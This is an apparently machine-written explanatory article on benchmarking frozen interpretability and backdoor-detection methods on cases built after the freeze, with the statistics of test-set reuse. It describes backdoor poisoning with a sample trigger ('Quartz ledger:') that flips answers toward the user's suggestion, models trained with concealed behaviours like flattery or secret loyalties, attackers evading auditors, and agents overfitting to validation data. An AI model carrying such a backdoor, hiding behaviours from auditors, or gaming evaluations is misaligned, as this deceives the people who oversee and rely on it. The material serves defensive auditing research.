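# Testing frozen discovery methods on cases built afterwards: benchmark design and the risk of overfitting

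## What is a frozen discovery method, and why build its test afterwards?

A discovery method is a procedure that examines a system and reports structure that the user did not specify in advance. The system is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and nobody can tell what they do simply by reading them. Discovery methods are used in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, and in auditing, the search for faults in a network before people rely on it.

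Researchers mostly develop these methods on a handful of networks whose answers they already know. That is a sensible way to start, but if they kept adjusting a method until it gave the right answers on those networks, its success there is weak evidence that it will work on the next one. One solution is to stop changing the method and then build new networks to test it on.

### What these methods take in and give back

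A circuit finder takes a network and a task and returns a circuit, the subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out the task. In the task called indirect object identification, for example, a language model given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) takes its circuit for this task from the literature on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. That circuit has 18 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word of a text to another.

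A trigger finder looks for backdoors in a model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example of a backdoor. Someone trains a model to answer "What is the capital of Peru?" with Lima, even when the user suggests Quito. An attacker then puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training questions and changes their target answers to agree with the user. The finished model still answers Lima to ordinary questions, but switches to the user's suggestion of Quito when the phrase comes first. The phrase is the trigger, and the misbehaviour it switches on is the payload. A trigger finder has to recover the phrase without being told what it is. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that does this in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Models with such backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned training text, so the scanner can extract it. It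 also uses distinctive patterns that appear in the models' attention heads and output probabilities when the trigger is present.

An audit for hidden behaviour produces a plain-language description of something a model does but does not disclose when asked. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI agent (a language model that plans and uses tools over many steps) questions each model and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. Another language model decides whether any guess is correct.

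The developers of an image classifier have thousands of pictures, each labelled from a fixed list, so they can measure accuracy by counting correct answers. A discovery method has far fewer cases, because each case is a whole network or task; Haklay and colleagues worked with six. Its answers are also open-ended, so somebody has to decide what counts as a match. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, three methods that optimise prompts never found the planted trigger, but returned generic strings that got past the model's safety training. Those methods would pass a test of whether a string produces bad output, but fail one that requires the planted phrase.

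Often nobody knows the right answer. Earlier researchers had labeled one attention head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word just before. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An automated method that disagreed with the published label would have scored lower, perhaps wrongly.

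A planted case is a system into which the test's builder has put a structure or behaviour, so that the builder knows the correct answer. A control case has nothing planted and is used to count false findings. Controls also need to be built carefully. For *TokenScanner* (2026), a trigger finder for image generators, the researchers trained 120 harmless add-ons per applicable attack with the same configurations as the backdoored ones, leaving out only the backdoor. Otherwise a detector could score well by recognising the training configuration.

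A known case is a system whose correct answer was available to the method's developers while they worked. A held-out item is a new input for a task and model they already know, such as a sentence about Sarah and Michael used to test a circuit for the Mary-and-John task. A held-out case is a model, task, mechanism or behaviour that the developers have not seen. Success on held-out items shows that the circuit covers more sentences, but not whether the discovery method would work on another network, which is what its users want to know.

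### What has to stop changing

A frozen method is a discovery method whose code, settings, prompts, thresholds and stopping rule can no longer change. Code is easy to freeze, but minor settings can also encode the answer to a test case. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses probes, which are simple detectors that read a network's internal activity. A probe can be attached at any layer of a network, and the choice affects the score. The researchers picked each layer using the base model, fixed it, and only then applied the probe to the model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a specific behaviour so that others can test methods on it. If they had picked the layer that worked best on the model organism, they would have fitted the method to the case meant to test it.

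An AI agent has many more parts that can change. The method includes its prompts, the underlying model, the software harness that connects the model to its tools, and the point where it must stop. The agent in *AuditBench* investigates until it has generated 25,000 tokens (word fragments) and then gives ten predictions. A developer who sees poor results and raises either number has made a new method. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) froze the prompts, evaluators and analysis code before its holdout run, and it gives the version number of each harness. The preregistration (a plan that researchers file before they run a study) for *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) also names the computing card and its driver, with one permitted change before the first replication call. These details matter because the same model can produce different text on different hardware.

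The way answers are judged must also be fixed in advance. A judge who decides what counts as close enough only after seeing an unexpected answer can turn a miss into a hit. If the judge is a language model, its version and instructions should be frozen too. A human judge can't be frozen, so the best available substitute is to use a written scoring rule and not tell the judge which method produced which answer. The rule should also specify how many guesses the method gets and which run counts if its output varies between runs.

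A method can be frozen to different degrees. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each of its analyses by how much its researchers had settled beforehand: thresholds frozen in a recorded commit before the run, a reading rule written down before anyone saw the result, a decision rule that existed only in the code, or a pilot with no decision rule at all. Few studies are so explicit, so a reader who sees only the word "frozen" should ask which of these it means.

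### Eighteen out of twenty

A hypothetical team develops a trigger finder on twenty small networks, each with one trigger that the team knows. After months of adjustment, the finder recovers the trigger in eighteen of them. That result could mislead in three ways, which need different remedies.

One is chance success through selection. The team tried many versions and kept the best, so part of the winner's lead is luck. Luck contributes more when there are more versions and fewer networks. This can happen without any cheating. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) acknowledge a mild case in *Localize-and-Detect*. Their method looks for biased content that an attacker has planted in a model. They designed two of its filtering conditions after inspecting false alarms on their clean models, so, as they point out, those models are not a held-out test of the two conditions.

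A finder can also specialise in a familiar kind of case, so that it works through more than luck, but only on networks like the twenty. Sun and colleagues ran a released trigger scanner, with its code unchanged, on several sorts of model. On a public backdoored model, it ranked the true trigger first and extracted it under 288 of 510 decoding configurations. On a model they trained with the scanner's own released script, it extracted the trigger under 316. On two models from a different study, whose triggers worked every time, the extraction score was zero. The training of those two models differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear.

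Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on a backdoored model reproducing poisoned text it has memorized. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 samples drawn from the model was related to the backdoor. This tested the premise but not the full scanner, which AI News reported focuses on fixed triggers. Similarly, the methods in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, which looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

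Leaked answers are the remaining problem, and the hardest to notice. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain circuits from published papers. When asked directly, without any experimental results, Claude could list the heads of the Mary-and-John circuit by layer and number and give the function of each. GPT-5, which served as judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit. The leak was not apparent from the analysis itself, where Claude's output never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and its reproduction contained errors. The researchers then scrambled increasing shares of the experimental results. Accuracy held up under moderate scrambling and fell sharply once the scrambled share passed 70%, so memory cannot fully explain the agent's accuracy, though it may have contributed.

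Answers can also leak through the way test data is built. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) studies such structural shortcuts in the data researchers use to evaluate automated explanations of neurons. It reports, among other things, an overlap between training and test items in a tool called delphi.

### Four tests for the same finder

Running the finder on its own twenty networks checks whether it is broken. A pass rules out very little else, because selection, specialisation or leaks could each have produced it.

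Now suppose a colleague made ten other networks last year and kept them as a private test set, which developers are scored on but cannot read. If the finder recovers nine triggers on its first submission, the team cannot have tuned it to those phrases. But if the team submits thirty versions and publishes the best, the result suffers from adaptive overfitting, which means the score is inflated because earlier results on the test set influenced later decisions. The old set may also come from the same training script as the twenty networks, in which case the test would not reveal specialisation to that script.

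*AuditBench* falls short of this arrangement. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of the 56 models for developing their auditing tools, so that round of adjustment did not use the other 44. But the team had made all 56 models itself, so the developers had already seen the 44.

For a stricter test, the team freezes the finder before the colleague trains ten new networks. These networks did not exist while the finder was changing, so they cannot have influenced any version of it. The team also cannot select a version by its score on them, as long as only the first score counts. Old papers cannot leak the answers either, unless the colleague reuses a published trigger. The score can still reflect luck, because the sample is small, and specialisation, if the colleague keeps to the familiar recipe. Sun and colleagues did something similar with controls. They trained six more clean models after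 fixing their detection rule, and the method flagged none of them. This is the right order, but six is a small sample. A method that wrongly flags a third of all clean models would still flag none of six about one time in eleven.

Finally, the colleague reads the frozen finder's code and tries to defeat it. This is called adversarial construction, which means building cases to expose a method's weaknesses within its stated scope. If the finder relies on memorised text, the colleague looks for a way of training that leaves little of it behind. The colleague might also plant a long phrase if the finder relies on phrases being short. A finder that still works on these cases does not depend on the peculiarities of one training script, or at least not on any that the colleague thought of.

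A method's stated scope affects which failures count against it. Sun and colleagues also ran the trigger scanner on 18 poisoned models whose bad behaviour was set off by a whole type of task rather than a trigger phrase, and it flagged none of them. That matters to anyone who hoped the scanner would catch poisoning in general, but it is hardly a flaw in a tool for finding phrases. Its extraction score of zero on two models with working triggers is a much fairer criticism.

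Potts, in *Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of lecture slides on language technology, asks whether a failure lies in the model or the dataset. A test builder who wants to beat the method can set a task that no method could do. The builder can also go wrong through adversarial filtering, which keeps only the examples on which a particular system fails, so that system necessarily scores zero. Bowman, in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, calls this "unfixably broken as a way of creating benchmark test sets", though he allows that it can help to analyse a model's behaviour. To avoid this, the colleague should report all ten networks, including any that the finder solved.

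### Secrecy and order in time

A private test set has to stay secret for as long as the developers keep working on the finder. That secrecy can fail without anyone noticing, for example when someone mentions a trigger in a talk or shares a training script that reveals how the networks were made. A set built after the freeze depends less on secrecy, because networks that did not exist when the finder was frozen cannot have shaped it. Their builder could publish the triggers immediately without spoiling the test.

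If a frozen AI agent has web access, its new test cases must also be kept secret, because it could find triggers that someone published an hour ago. Haklay and colleagues used Claude without any means of retrieving documents, and they note that a system with search would have to account for what it can look up. For any method, a set built after the freeze provides this protection only once. After the developers have seen the results and gone back to work, the ten new networks are known cases like the first twenty.

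Some careful studies control the order of their steps but build nothing after the freeze. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of arithmetic errors in language models, froze a separate plan for each model before any held-out result for that model existed, but the frozen folders already contained the held-out data files. *Before the Choice* (2026) similarly locked 4,800 test worlds, evaluated once, and did not adjust thresholds afterwards. Such precautions stop researchers from changing the criteria for success after seeing the results, but earlier acquaintance with the test cases can still shape the method. Building the cases after the freeze can prevent this.

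### The auditing game

The idea entered AI safety as a game, and its best-known early description is in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), where Evan Hubinger sets out the views of Olah, who then led the Clarity team at OpenAI. One researcher modifies a network, for example so that it classifies pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another researcher receives only the modified network and has to work out what changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at the errors. The team wanted techniques that catch problems reliably and do not have to "get lucky".

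In 2021 Hubinger proposed a fuller version for language models, with three players. A judge specifies how the model should behave. An attacker alters the model to violate that specification as badly as possible without the auditor detecting it. The auditor can inspect the model's internals but has neither its training data nor the original model, and the judge scores the auditor's description against the real change. The attacker may know what the auditor has done and plans to do, so the construction is fully adversarial. Hubinger also recognized that planted answers can be wrong. In one of his examples, the attacker removes every mention of a certain kind of language model from the training data, but the auditor finds that the trained model knows about that kind anyway. The judge gives the auditor a high score because the attacker's change had not worked.

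A later proposal, written under Hubinger's guidance, has two teams. The Blue Team claims that its method can detect some internal property, and the Red Team designs a pass-or-fail test of that claim. For example, the Red Team might train one network to play chess well and another to make random legal moves, then ask which one is searching for good outcomes. Anyone could answer by watching a few games, without using the Blue Team's method, so a judge has to make sure that the Blue Team passes by using its method as initially described. This requirement is close to a freeze. After each pass, the Red Team builds a harder test.

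The proposal also describes a circular problem. To test a detector of some internal property, the Red Team needs networks that it knows have the property, but it may not be able to know this without a working detector. Triggers mostly avoid this problem because the builder can type the phrase and observe the network's response. This is a practical reason to begin with planted phrases and behaviours, as Anthropic did with a planted objective in its 2025 blind auditing game.

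## How does reusing known cases inflate a method's score?

Suppose the team with the trigger finder tested fifty variants of it on the same twenty networks, and the changes made no real difference, so that every variant would recover the trigger in half of all networks of this kind. On only twenty networks, a variant's score has a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 20}$, or about 0.11. Nearly three quarters of the variants will score between 40% and 60%. But the best variant will typically score about 75%, because the largest of fifty independent draws from a bell curve lies about 2.25 standard errors above the average.

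If the team then runs that variant on twenty new networks, it should expect ten triggers, not fifteen. The variant works as well as before, but its first score was inflated because the team chose it for that score.

The team in the example found eighteen of the twenty triggers. If its method had a true rate of 50% and none of the fifty variants improved on it, the chance that any variant would find at least eighteen is about 1%. But if the true rate were 70%, the best of the fifty would find about eighteen on average, so a team that reports 90% may well have a method that finds only 70% of triggers.

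### How far the arithmetic depends on its assumptions

The example assumes that all variants are equally good. If their true rates instead varied around 50% by about as much as the noise does, the winner would score roughly 86% and have a true rate of roughly 68%, so about half of its lead over the average would be real. Choosing the variant that scores best on known cases is therefore a reasonable way to find a better method, but the winner's score on those cases is a bad estimate of its true rate.

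It also assumes that the variants' errors are independent, but variants of one program share most of their code and tend to fail on the same networks. The luck in each score can be split into a part that all the variants share and a part specific to each. The shared part moves all fifty scores together, so it gives no variant an advantage. If the correlation between scores is $\rho$, the winner's expected lead is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.5 the winner scores about 68% instead of 75%, and at 0.9 about 58%. Selecting among fifty identical variants would not inflate the score, although their common score could still be too high or too low by chance.

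Entries in real contests can be very similar. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, examined a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine learning competitions. When they rescored the top fifty submissions on random halves of the hidden data, most of the scores moved up or down together. They attributed this to related classifiers that failed on roughly the same photos.

The number of cases matters much more than the number of variants. A thousand independent variants would raise the winner's expected score on twenty networks only to about 85%. With 2,000 networks instead of twenty, the best of fifty would score only about 52.5%.

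### The guarantee for methods chosen in advance

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far luck can carry a score. Take one method, fixed before anyone draws the $n$ test cases, and let $\hat p$ be its observed success rate and $p$ its true rate. Then, for any margin $\varepsilon$,

$$P(|\hat p - p| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

The inequality requires the cases to be independent draws from one population, but it needs no other information about the method or the cases. With twenty cases, the right-hand side falls to 5% when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.30. A single run on twenty new networks therefore gives the true rate to within about 30 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This margin is wide partly because the inequality has to hold for every possible true rate.

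For $k$ methods fixed in advance, one adds up their separate chances of going wrong. This is the union bound, and it gives

$$P(\text{any score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

Testing fifty methods instead of one on twenty cases widens the 95% margin of error from 30 points to 44. A winning score of 75% is then compatible with a true rate of 50%, or even 31%. The margin grows fairly slowly as more methods are tried, because at a fixed confidence level it scales as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ for $k$ methods and $n$ cases.

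### What changes when scores guide the next attempt

The team in the example developed its fifty variants as it tested them. When variant 7 missed three networks with long trigger phrases, the team gave variant 8 a longer search. Variant 8 therefore depends partly on those twenty networks, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it, because the inequality assumes that the method was chosen independently of the cases.

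The union bound also fails, because nobody can list the methods in advance. The list would have to include every version of variant 8 that the team might have written in response to the first seven scores. A run on twenty networks has 21 possible scores, so seven runs have about 1.8 billion possible histories. The union bound can still be applied to all possible histories, but the logarithm of their number grows in proportion to the number of runs, $k$, so the error bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. Going from 100 runs to 10,000 multiplies the bound by about 1.4 if the methods were fixed in advance, and by ten if each could depend on earlier scores.

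Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack that actually reaches the larger error. The attacker, who has to guess hidden yes-or-no labels, submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote of them on each item. Each list kept agrees with the scored labels slightly more than expected by chance, and the vote adds these slight advantages together. In their simulation, the score on a leaderboard of 4,000 labels improved steadily with the number of submissions, but the final list was no better than a coin flip on 8,000 other labels.

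A trigger finder is less vulnerable to this attack than a detector that only outputs "backdoored" or "clean", because random phrases almost never match the planted phrase, and a majority vote among wrong phrases can't produce the right one. But a team can do something similar by accident if it tests the parts of a method on the known cases, keeps the parts that seem to help, and then scores the assembled method on the same cases.

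Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this habit in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items (data kept back for testing), each with 10,000 attributes and a random label. The attributes were unrelated to the label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept only those that showed the same correlation in the holdout set, and combined the best 500. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets. Its holdout score was inflated because the analyst had already used the same holdout data to choose the attributes.

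### Ways of giving away less

Limiting what developers learn about the test set can reduce this inflation. Dwork and colleagues do this with Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls all access to the holdout set. When developers submit a method, the algorithm compares its training score with its holdout score. If the gap is below a threshold, such as four percentage points plus some random noise, it returns the training score, and the developers learn only that the two scores roughly agree. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score with fresh noise and deducts one unit from a budget. Once the budget runs out, the algorithm stops returning scores.

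The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single item in a dataset can affect the answers people get. If the answers would have been nearly the same without a particular network, developers can't tune their method to that network. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of safe checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of checks that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. In their simulation, Thresholdout removed the false 63%. When they gave twenty of the attributes a weak but real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

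Adding noise to the score is a remedy for large test sets. In a set of twenty networks, one network moves the score by five points, so noise large enough to hide that change would also hide most of the differences the team wants to see. Even with 10,000 holdout items, Dwork and colleagues used smaller parameter values than their proof requires.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and suits a public leaderboard. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. Suppose the margin is ten points and the finder's variants score 50%, 55%, 70% and 75% in turn. The board shows 50%, 50%, 70% and 70%. The team can't build on the small gains, which are the ones most likely to be noise. A score can rise by ten points only a few times before it reaches 100%, so the board's whole history takes few bits to write down. This makes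 the union bound useful again.

The Ladder's worst-case error grows only as $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. The majority-vote attack biased its scores only slightly. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions from the photo contest, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, so withholding small gains did little harm there. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, and it weakens if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Laboratories that share their scores with one another would weaken the guarantee in much the same way.

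*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method for AI systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep those that do better on a fixed test. The system receives no scores and learns only which change, if any, the test accepted. REUSE divides its permitted chance of error among all possible histories of these decisions. With eight proposals per round, for example, there are 2,304 possible histories by the tenth round if two earlier rounds ended in an acceptance. Each possible comparison therefore has to pass a very strict test.

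In their experiment, most false improvements seem to have come from ordinary selection without significance testing, and far fewer from later proposals adapting to earlier results. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, with 2,000 test items and thirty repetitions. Accepting the best apparent improvement in every round led to 75 false acceptances, nearly a fifth of the total. REUSE made none, and its real improvement was about the same, at 7.02 percentage points compared with 7.04. A conventional correction for the number of comparisons, which ignores adaptive choice, also made none, but it accepted so few changes that real improvement fell to 2.35 points. Even an uncorrected 5% significance test on each change reduced the false acceptances to four.

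The inflation was also small. Under the careless rule, the final system's improvement looked 0.43 points larger on the reused test than on separate data. This is somewhat reassuring for a team with 2,000 test items, but much less so for a team with twenty networks, because its standard error is ten times larger.

### When a benchmark has several ways to win

Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may explain why reuse often does little harm in practice. Researchers who respond only when a method clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Allouah and Duchi argue in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports several criteria. Few submissions become the new best on a single overall score, but when readers can weight ten criteria as they like, many submissions can be best under some weighting,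 and each one gives its developers more information about the test set.

They compare how large the test set must be to track the best score under every weighting of the criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows as $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of $\log k$, the required size grows as $\sqrt{k}$, as fast as if every adaptive submission had to be scored accurately. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would double the required size in the first case and multiply it by ten in the second.

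Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with between five and ten criteria each. They generated thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, and combined the rules that looked best into one final entry. In the first version, the attacker saw an entry's overall score only when it set a new record. In the second, it saw the full scores of any entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on every criterion. The final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials in the first version and 95.2% in the second. On the benchmark HELM Lite, the figures were 0.8% and 99.2%.

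No honest developer works like this, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Still, discovery methods are nearly always judged on several criteria. A trigger finder might be scored on how many triggers it recovers, how many clean networks it flags, and how long it takes, with separate figures for short and long phrases. A team that reads all these figures after every run gets far more guidance from its twenty networks than it would from a single score.

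Their remedy, the Frontier Ladder, keeps a new result only if that result improves on the earlier ones by a clear margin under at least one permitted weighting. It also adds noise to what it releases. Requiring a margin reduced false winners in the attacks, but larger margins can hide real progress. A benchmark could also permit fewer weightings, but it would then be less useful to readers who care about the ones it drops.

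### Can a short method have absorbed the test?

There is a good argument that the worry about reusing known cases is excessive. In 2021 Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang proposed estimating overfitting by how much information is needed to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. A trigger finder may run to thousands of lines of code, but most of them will be standard. If the referee could rebuild it from "search phrases of up to eight tokens, score them by attention pattern, stop at 0.7", that description is too short to contain much information about the answers to a large test.

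Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, set out the bound behind this argument. Suppose that somebody fixes a set of $M$ possible descriptions before seeing the test data, and that each one determines a method without further reference to the data. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the observed and true rates is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

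for every method on the list. This is Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound, and $M$ takes the place of $k$. It does not matter how adaptively the developers searched, because whatever they ended up with was already on the list. A description of $b$ bits allows at most $2^b$ methods, so the error grows as $\sqrt{b/n}$.

Bertran and colleagues tested the idea on AI research agents, which have the advantage that they can be restarted with no memory. One agent, the explorer, was built on Claude Opus. It improved a model over many attempts and saw the model's score on a validation set each time. Another agent compressed the resulting strategy into a 32-token note. A fresh agent received this note and the training data, but no validation data, and tried to reproduce the result. Across eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, it came within 5% of the explorer's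 score or beat it at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Fresh agents that received an empty note did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the notes did carry information.

The researchers also replaced the score the explorer received after each attempt with a single bit showing whether the new model beat the best so far. The explorer did as well as before, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. With 5,000 validation items and at most 50 attempts, this setup has a formally guaranteed margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

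To check that the notes could fail, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate held-out data. Fresh agents with 128-token notes reproduced none of these 38 results and failed on 6 of the other 64. The result is clear, but the cheating was crude. The agents trained directly on validation examples, and some validation sets were much smaller than in the main experiments. The experiment did not test for subtler overfitting, such as picking whichever of fifty similar variants scored highest by luck.

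The description-length argument is convincing for tests with thousands of items, because a short description can't contain the answers to 5,000 questions. It also fits with findings that scores on heavily reused benchmarks often hold up better than the worst case would suggest. But it gives little reassurance to a team with twenty cases. Naming one of fifty variants takes less than six bits, yet in the opening example, picking a lucky variant was enough to raise the score from 50% to 75%.

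The argument also assumes that the person or model reading the description has not already seen the test. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may have memorized validation data during training. They suggest using data collected after the model's training ended, which is similar to building the test cases after the method is frozen.

### What freezing restores

Dwork and colleagues write that before their reusable holdout, the only known safe approach was to collect a fresh holdout set each time a decision depended on earlier results. Thresholdout and the Ladder exist because repeatedly collecting new data is expensive. But a fresh set is still the most practical choice for someone with a few dozen networks, since the alternatives need far more cases than are usually available for testing a discovery method.

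When new networks are drawn independently of the finder after the team has frozen it, Hoeffding's inequality applies again in its simplest form, with one method and $k = 1$. The first run on twenty new networks has a margin of 30 points either way, whether the team tried fifty variants or five thousand, and however long it studied the old networks. That margin is still wide, and narrowing it takes more cases, but the new score has no tendency to be too high, unlike the score on the old networks.

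This holds for one run. If the team freezes two finalists and reports the better one, it has to use the union bound with $k = 2$. Repairing the finder and rerunning it on the same networks is adaptive reuse again. The new networks must also be independent of one another. Twenty copies of one network with slightly different training may provide only about as much evidence as two or three independent cases.

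Freezing a method does not make the test cases representative. The true rate in Hoeffding's inequality is the rate over the population the cases come from. If all twenty new networks come from the team's old training script, generating a thousand more with it would make the estimate more precise, but the estimate would still apply only to networks from that script.

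## How much overfitting have fresh test sets revealed?

In theory, years of reuse can make a test worthless. To measure the harm in practice, researchers have built new versions of some heavily used tests and run existing methods on both the old and new versions. Most of these studies concern image classifiers, and most have found little harm from reuse.

### Two rebuilt image tests

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 10,000 pictures reserved for testing. By 2018, researchers had been competing on those pictures for almost ten years. That year, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test of about 2,000 pictures from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*). They matched the search keywords within each class as well as the classes themselves, because a class could lean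 towards an unusual keyword. The most common one for airplanes was "stealth bomber". They also removed near-duplicates of the old pictures, and ran no classifier on the new ones until the set was complete.

A year later, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did the same for ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, using 10,000 new photographs. They also tested more classifiers on the new CIFAR-10 set. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop equaled about five years of progress.

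| Test | Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best of those tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, a widely used design | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, a simpler method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best of those tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

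The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed on the new tests, even though these drops look like overfitting. Each point of improvement on the old CIFAR-10 test came with about 1.7 points on the new one, and each point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1, so ten years of research had produced better classifiers.

### Was the new test harder?

Recht and colleagues divide the change in a classifier's error rate into three parts. Let $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ be its error rates on the old and new test sets, and let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be its error rates over all the pictures that the old and new collection procedures could have produced. Then

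$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The term $L_S - L_D$ is the adaptivity gap, which measures how much tuning a classifier on the old test set inflates its score there. The distribution gap, $L_D - L_{D'}$, measures how much harder or easier the new kind of picture is. The remaining term is random error from sampling the new pictures. With 10,000 pictures, this error is about one point at most, at 95% confidence, so it can't explain an eleven-point drop.

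One classifier's scores on the old and new tests aren't enough to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, but comparing many classifiers helps. Designers of later classifiers had more opportunity to adapt them to the old test, so if overfitting had produced their lead, much of it should disappear on new pictures. Instead, Shake-Shake, a later CIFAR-10 network, led ResNet-110 by 3.6 points on the old test and by 7.8 on the new one.

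The lead grows partly because accuracy is being measured near its ceiling. In their 2018 paper, Recht and colleagues also compared error counts, and by that measure the better classifiers did worse. The simpler networks made roughly twice as many errors on the new pictures as on the original ones, while some of the more accurate networks made three times as many.

A simple model in the 2019 paper shows how a somewhat harder test could produce both results without any overfitting. It gives each picture a difficulty and each classifier a skill, and uses a bell curve to convert the difference between them into the chance of a correct answer. If the new pictures are all harder by the same amount, every classifier's accuracy drops by the same number of standard deviations on that curve. The CIFAR-10 figures in the table fit this well, since the best classifier and the random-features method both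 drop by about 0.45 standard deviations.

Small differences in how photographs are chosen can make a test this much harder. Recht and colleagues asked at least ten online workers whether each candidate photograph showed the object in its label, and recorded the share who said it did (the selection rate). They then built three ImageNet tests from these candidates, all with correct labels. Accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test when they used the photographs with the highest selection rates, and 12 points lower when they tried to match the original's selection rates.

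That matching had a flaw, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain with coins in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Suppose one pile contains trick coins that always land heads and another contains fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads each time, those coins will look identical to the trick coins, but they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips. Similarly, a confusing photograph can get a high selection rate by luck, and the new candidates included more confusing photographs than ImageNet, which earlier researchers had already filtered.

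Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to forty workers. The new photographs had seemed slightly easier than the originals, but their average selection rate was now 80.7%, compared with 85.2% for the originals. After correcting for this bias, the researchers estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

Overfitting could explain some of those 3.6 points. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse may have inflated every classifier's score by about the same amount, which would leave their ranking unchanged. To rule this out, they would need old and new pictures drawn from exactly the same source.

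### Competitions with a hidden half

Kaggle randomly divides each competition's test set into a public part and a private part. It shows contestants their scores on the public part while the competition runs, then uses the private part once to decide the winner. Because the split is random, neither part should be harder than the other, so a consistent drop from public to private scores suggests adaptive overfitting.

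*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It looked most closely at 34 that used plain accuracy. The two scores rose together in all but one of these, and the exception had a split that was not properly random. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, its effect was typically less than one percentage point.

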